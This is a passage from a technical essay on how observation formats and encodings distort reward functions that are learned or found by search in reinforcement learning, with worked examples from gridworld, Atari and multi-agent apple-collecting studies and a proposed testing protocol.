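This trick also works for formulas. For any reversible re-encoding z = T(x), one can distil R(T⁻¹(z)) from the new inputs and convert the resulting formula back to x. The function hasn't changed, so a different formula points to an extraction error or to a formula search whose results vary between runs. To detect encoding dependence, one has to give the original network displays it has never received or repeat the outer search in another format.

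### Reward models that depended on the display

The clearest examples of encoding dependence come from Michaud and colleagues, who trained reward models to predict the true rewards of simple games from an expert's play. The models were fitted to data rather than found by an outer search. Some of them learned unexpected rules, even though exact labels should make a reward easier to learn than noisy human judgements would.

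One environment was a grid shown as an 11×11 greyscale image. In each episode, a goal block appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent earned a reward of 1 for covering it and 0 otherwise. The model received the images from before and after each move. The environment's code finds the goal in the first image and checks whether the agent covers it in the second. Gradient maps showed that the model depended almost entirely on the second image, so it couldn't be doing the same calculation.

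Michaud and colleagues guessed that the reward network had learned another rule, which outputs 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if none is. The two rules agree in the training data because the agent's block hides the goal when the agent reaches it. They tested the guess with images made by hand.

| Image after the move | True reward | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
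| Two goals, with the agent on one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | Negative |

The first two rows confirm the guess. The third shows that the formula was not quite right, because it predicts 0 for many goals while the model gave a large negative number. A better fit would make the reward fall as the number of visible goals rises, but it would still depend on whether the goal is drawn. If the game drew the agent as an outline, leaving the goal visible underneath, even an exact copy of this model would probably give no reward for reaching the goal.

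Relying on the display did little harm in one changed environment. With goals in both corners, the model gave a reward of about 0 when the agent reached a goal, where the true reward was 1, and slightly less than 0 elsewhere, where the true reward was 0. Still, policies trained on the model and on the true reward had almost identical returns, presumably because reaching a goal was still the agent's best option. Michaud and colleagues describe a change that would do more damage, which is adding an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it. The model would reward the agent for touching the object, and the true return would be 0.

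They also trained models on two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, in which the reward was 1 for scoring and 0 otherwise. To find out which parts of the screen mattered, they blurred one region at a time. In Breakout the output depended mostly on the ball, but in Seaquest it depended most consistently on the score display. This is because Seaquest updates its display on the same step as the reward, so a model can predict the reward by detecting that the display's pixels have changed, without interpreting the digits. Breakout updates its display one step later, which is too late to help predict the reward.

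When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the Breakout model's outputs stayed the same and the Seaquest model's became much noisier. They then trained policies for 10 million steps in each condition and scored them by the true reward:

| Game | Score display | Return with true reward | Return with reward model | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
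| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

The noisy Seaquest rewards still trained a policy that did better than random play. Its return was 24% lower than with the display, but the Breakout policy's return fell 37% even though its rewards had not changed, and policies trained on the true reward also did worse without the display. The policies may have used the score, or the results may vary a lot between runs, which the table can't rule out because it gives one return per condition and no spread. So these figures don't show that the noise in the rewards did any damage, or that the models were good, since none reached 60% of the return from the true reward.

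In Breakout, an outer search might have produced a reward network that relies on the score display. A model fitted to labels makes an error whenever it gives the reward one step late, but a learner with a discount of 0.99 loses only 1% of the reward's value to that delay. An evolved network that rewards changes in the score display could therefore train learners almost as well as one that follows the ball.

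Display elements are one kind of distractor, a feature that is correlated with the reward without causing it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that distractors greatly increased the difference between the situations the reward was learned from and those agents later reached. A formula could therefore pass checks on the original data and still fail when an agent trains on it.

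### A sliding puck and its coordinates

Artifacts in coordinates are harder to see than a score counter. One may be present in the formula from the previous section that AI Feynman extracted from people's ratings of a robot arm sliding a puck. With the puck on the table, it reduces to

r = −23(ΔxΔy)²

*Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the labellers might have cared most about closeness along y because the goal is often far away along y, while its position varies much less along x. If so, the formula might reflect where the environment places its goals more than anything about the labellers.

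However, the Farama Foundation's *Slide*, which documents the task's current version, gives a range of −0.3 to 0.3 metres for the target's random offset along both axes. The manuscript may have used an older version, but either way the formula has no special weight for y to explain.

The formula does depend on the direction of the axes. A puck 0.3 metres from the target gets a reward of 0 along either axis, but along the diagonal, Δx and Δy are both 0.212 and the reward is −23 × 0.045² ≈ −0.047.

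Rotating the coordinates by 45° would show where this difference comes from. The new coordinates are

u = (Δx + Δy)/√2 and v = (Δy − Δx)/√2

and since ΔxΔy = (u² − v²)/2, the old formula becomes −5.75(u² − v²)². One would give AI Feynman the same labels with u and v as inputs. If it returned −5.75(u² − v²)² or something close, the labels really would favour those directions. If it returned −23(uv)², the lines of zero reward would have turned with the axes, and the pattern would come from a search that finds products of its inputs easily. The rotated version of the old formula is longer, so the search could also miss it for that reason alone, and one should compare how well both candidates fit the labels. The ordinary distance, √(u² + v²), has the same form in either set of coordinates.

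### Social inputs and social rewards

Designers also influence a formula by choosing which quantities the network receives. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, evolved rewards for groups of five agents that collect apples. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so greedy picking destroys the supply.

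Each agent's reward was its own apples, minus any penalties, plus the output of a small evolved network:

u = vᵀ ReLU(Wᵀf + b)

The input f holds five numbers, one for each player, with the agent's own number first. In the main version, each number is a running total of that player's recent rewards:

eₜ = 0.975eₜ₋₁ + rₜ

The network receives no information about apples, waste or the positions of other agents, so any formula for it must be about some agent's rewards. Finding a social term in the formula is therefore not a discovery. Evolution could determine only the signs and sizes of the terms.

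When Wang and colleagues evolved a separate network for each agent and grouped agents at random, the agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without a reward network. When all five agents shared one network and evolution selected networks by the group's total reward, the groups did very well. The same inputs thus led to selfish or cooperative rewards depending on what evolution selected for, so the selection criterion is better evidence about altruism than the presence of a social term.

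Wang and colleagues also compared the weights of the successful shared networks. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights in v was close to zero, while in Harvest both were large and had opposite signs. They concluded that in Cleanup it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding, while Harvest perhaps needed a more complex rule to prevent overexploitation. This is plausible, but the size of an output weight means little by itself, because doubling W and b while halving v leaves the function unchanged. One therefore has to rule out an effect of the network's parameterisation, as with the spikes near r = 1 in the learned drift function. Plotting u against the other players' rewards would avoid the problem.

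The order of the four other players in the input can also mislead the reader. It has no stable meaning, because each game draws new partners at random. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason the first-layer weights took arbitrary positive values. A formula with a different coefficient for each partner would therefore describe chance differences, and one coefficient for the partners' total would be enough.

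The running total also hides how much an apple is worth. Suppose the formula includes 0.1 times another player's total. One apple then adds 0.1 immediately, 0.0975 on the next step, and so on. With the learners' discount of 0.99, the sum is

0.1 / (1 − 0.975 × 0.99) ≈ 2.9

An agent would therefore get nearly three times as much reward when another player eats an apple as the 1 it gets directly for eating one itself, even though the coefficient of 0.1 looks like mild concern for others. Anyone reporting a formula with a smoothed input should also give the total effect of a single event.

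Wang and colleagues also tried a second input code, in which each number was a prediction of a player's future reward. Groups generally did worse and were less stable with this code, probably because the predictions are poor until the agents have learned to make them. The published weights are only for the code that uses running totals. Converting both codes' formulas to the effect of one extra apple and comparing them would test whether the difference between Cleanup and Harvest depends on the code. One could also add the amount of waste and the number of nearby apples to the inputs and repeat the search. If a reward for clearing waste then replaced the social terms, that would show that those terms had partly been substitutes for information the network lacked.

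### A test protocol

The tests below are listed in order of increasing effort. The first distils the same network again from re-encoded inputs, as described above, using a change of units, a shift, and a rotation where the inputs are coordinates. Any part of the formula that does not persist across these encodings is an extraction error, and there is no point in investigating the network until that error is fixed.

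The next step is to mask every part of the observation that displays information about the task without being part of it, such as scores, lives, timers and status lights. Replacing each one with a constant shows how much the reward depends on it. This comparison should use rewards with any potential-based shaping removed. Handmade inputs then distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions on ordinary data, as the images with no goal and two goals did.

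Permuting the inputs tests whether the network evaluates equivalent scenes similarly. In the rebuilt Ackley and Littman world, a creature has the same six sensors in each of four directions. Swapping all the north and east readings produces a different but equally plausible scene, and there is no obvious reason why a carnivore to the north should be worse than one to the east. If the swap changes the network's evaluation a lot, the formula's separate coefficients for the two directions may reflect chance in the search or a quirk of the world's layout.

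None of these tests shows what the search would have found in another format, so the strongest test is to repeat it. The sensors in the same world, which code a carnivore by its nearness n, make a convenient example. Suppose nearness falls evenly between one and four cells and the extracted evaluation is −2n. A second format could give the distance d in cells, with 5 for "no carnivore in sight". It carries exactly the same information, but the simplest function that agrees with −2n for visible carnivores is now (d − 7)/3:

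| Carnivore | Nearness n | Evaluation −2n | Distance d | Evaluation (d − 7)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell away | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 cells away | 0.83 | −1.67 | 2 | −1.67 |
| 3 cells away | 0.67 | −1.33 | 3 | −1.33 |
| 4 cells away | 0.5 | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| Out of sight | 0 | 0 | 5 | −0.67 |

These creatures learn from changes in the evaluation. With −2n, each step away from a visible carnivore raises the evaluation by about 0.33, but the step that takes the carnivore out of sight raises it by 1. A biologist might conclude that the creatures have a special drive to hide. With (d − 7)/3, the last step also raises it by 0.33, so there is no sign of such a drive.

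A network with a hidden layer could represent either evaluation in either format, but the format may affect which one the search finds. To test this, one could run five searches with each format and divide the reward for the last step by the reward for an ordinary step. A ratio near 3 with nearness and near 1 with distance would mean that the drive to hide is an artifact of the format. A ratio near 3 with both would suggest that getting out of sight does help, because the networks that received distances would have needed a sharply nonlinear output to produce it. If the ratio ranged from 1 to 4 within each format, the search would not determine it, and one should not interpret its value in the formula.

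The example also shows why the easier test comes first. Distilling the original network from distances could return (d − 7)/3 because that formula is short, even though it is off by 0.67 whenever no carnivore is in sight. Someone who skipped the first test could mistake this extraction error for a difference between formats.

The last step of the protocol is to train new learners, which shows whether a difference in the formula affects what they learn. Everything except the format has to stay the same. McKinney and colleagues found that the design of the reward model and the mix of its training data can affect how badly a learned reward fails with new learners. The length of training matters too. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), policies trained from scratch on repaired rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and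 blood-glucose control, but performance in the glucose task deteriorated when training lasted much longer than it had during the repair. If learners in one format trained for longer, a failure like this could be mistaken for an effect of the format.

### Transfer to new bodies

If a formula describes what an agent should pursue, it should be useful to an agent with a different body. In their 2020 study of learned intrinsic rewards, Zheng and colleagues tested this in a 5×5 room with three objects. At the start of each lifetime, the environment drew a new value for each object, between −1 and 1 for A, between −0.5 and 0 for B, and between 0 and 0.5 for C. The learned reward encouraged agents to try A and C in the first episodes and keep returning to the better one, and it discouraged visits to B throughout.

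Zheng and colleagues then used this reward to train agents with reversed controls, so "left" moved them right and "up" moved them down. They also tried agents with four additional diagonal moves, and agents that learned by Q-learning instead of the actor-critic method used in the search. The reward helped all of these agents. Policies from two other meta-learning methods did poorly with reversed controls. Zheng and colleagues explain that the reward depends on changes in the agent's state, not on its actions, so the meaning of an action code doesn't matter.

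A formula for this network should therefore not need to include action codes, and one that did would probably contain an extraction error. But all these agents saw the room in the original format, so the experiments don't show how much the reward depends on how the objects are coded. Swapping the codes for A and B would test this. The network would then probably steer agents away from A, even in lifetimes when A was the most valuable object.

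A change of format is different from a change in the world. In another version of the room, A and C exchanged values every 250 episodes, and the learned reward turned negative a few episodes before each exchange, which made agents less committed to their current choice. A formula for this reward would depend on the number 250, which is specific to that environment. The number is not a format artifact, because the exchange happens every 250 episodes however the room is displayed.

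### Preventing format artifacts

The simplest way to prevent this is to hide the display before the search begins. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) covered the score with a black background in all seven of its Atari games, along with the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. Many environments also end an episode when the agent dies or a robot falls over, which reveals something about the task even to an agent that receives no reward. The experiments therefore replaced most of these endings with penalties and hid the loss of lives from the agent.

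Later work on reward models took similar precautions. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) masked the score and the number of lives, and *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023) masked all score-related pixels because reward models often focus on them. Masking works only for clues that researchers anticipate. Few people would have thought to mask the goal block in the gridworld, and masking it would have removed the task.

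A more thorough solution is to keep observations out of the network, as DiscoRL's meta-network does. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Kirsch, Flennerhag et al., 2021) explains why this helps. A loss network affects the learner only through backpropagation, which applies the same update rule to every weight. Shuffling the learner's inputs therefore changes the order of its weights but not the policy it learns, apart from differences due to random initialization. A recurrent network that serves as both policy and learning rule has separate weights for each input, so its learning can depend on their order.

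They showed the difference on three standard control tasks. A recurrent network of this kind did well with the original order of observations and actions but failed when they shuffled it. They also built a network from many copies of one small network, which receives observations but treats all inputs alike. It did about as well as the ordinary network with the original order and kept its performance after shuffling.

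Another experiment by Kirsch and colleagues shows a drawback of this protection. In a grid with a heart that gave a reward of +1 and a trap that gave −1, the ordinary network collected hearts from the start of each lifetime, while the symmetric one began with a reward near zero and had to learn which object was good. When the two rewards were swapped, the ordinary network collected the wrong object and the symmetric one still learned to collect the right one. Swapping the rewards is equivalent to swapping the codes for heart and trap, so a network that is unaffected by the choice of codes can't start with a preference for hearts.

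Leaving observations out of the network matters little to an engineer who wants a general learning rule, but it removes what a biologist needs to find out which things in the world a creature finds rewarding. A network without observations can't contain a fear of predators, and its formula could describe only how a creature learns to avoid whatever has hurt it. Supplying named features, such as the nearness of a predator, makes the formula readable but limits the possible drives to those the designers included, as in Cleanup and Harvest.

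Randomising the format during the search may be a better compromise. To transfer a learning rule from a grid world to balancing a pole, Kirsch and colleagues passed the observations through a new random linear mixture in every lifetime, so the rule could not rely on any particular encoding. For a reward network, the search would randomise only what the question treats as arbitrary. It could change colours, rotate coordinates and move the score display between lifetimes, but keep hearts recognisable. If it also exchanged hearts and traps at random, the network could no longer learn which of them is good.

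### No known rate

Apparently nobody has checked many rewards found by an outer search for format artifacts, so how common they are is unknown. Two of the three reward models that Michaud and colleagues examined in detail depended on how the game was drawn, but three models fitted to labels are weak evidence about evolved rewards.

The nearest comparison involves rewards designed by people. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested several exploration bonuses with two observation formats, a compact code for each grid cell and a colour image. With images, a bonus for varied behaviour held up best, probably because it depends little on how the state is represented, while the other bonuses failed on every task except an empty room. One of these, SimHash, counts visits to states by assigning each observation a short code, and the codes were too coarse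 to capture the important features of an image. So a reward with a fixed, readable definition can be useful in one format and nearly useless in another. The study measured how well agents learned and did not test whether a formula extracted from a reward would change with the format.

Reliably measuring how often searched rewards have format artifacts would take a lot of computation. If the protocol found artifacts in 10 of 30 searched rewards, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would still run from about 19% to 51%. That estimate would require 300 outer searches, with five searches in each of two formats for every reward.
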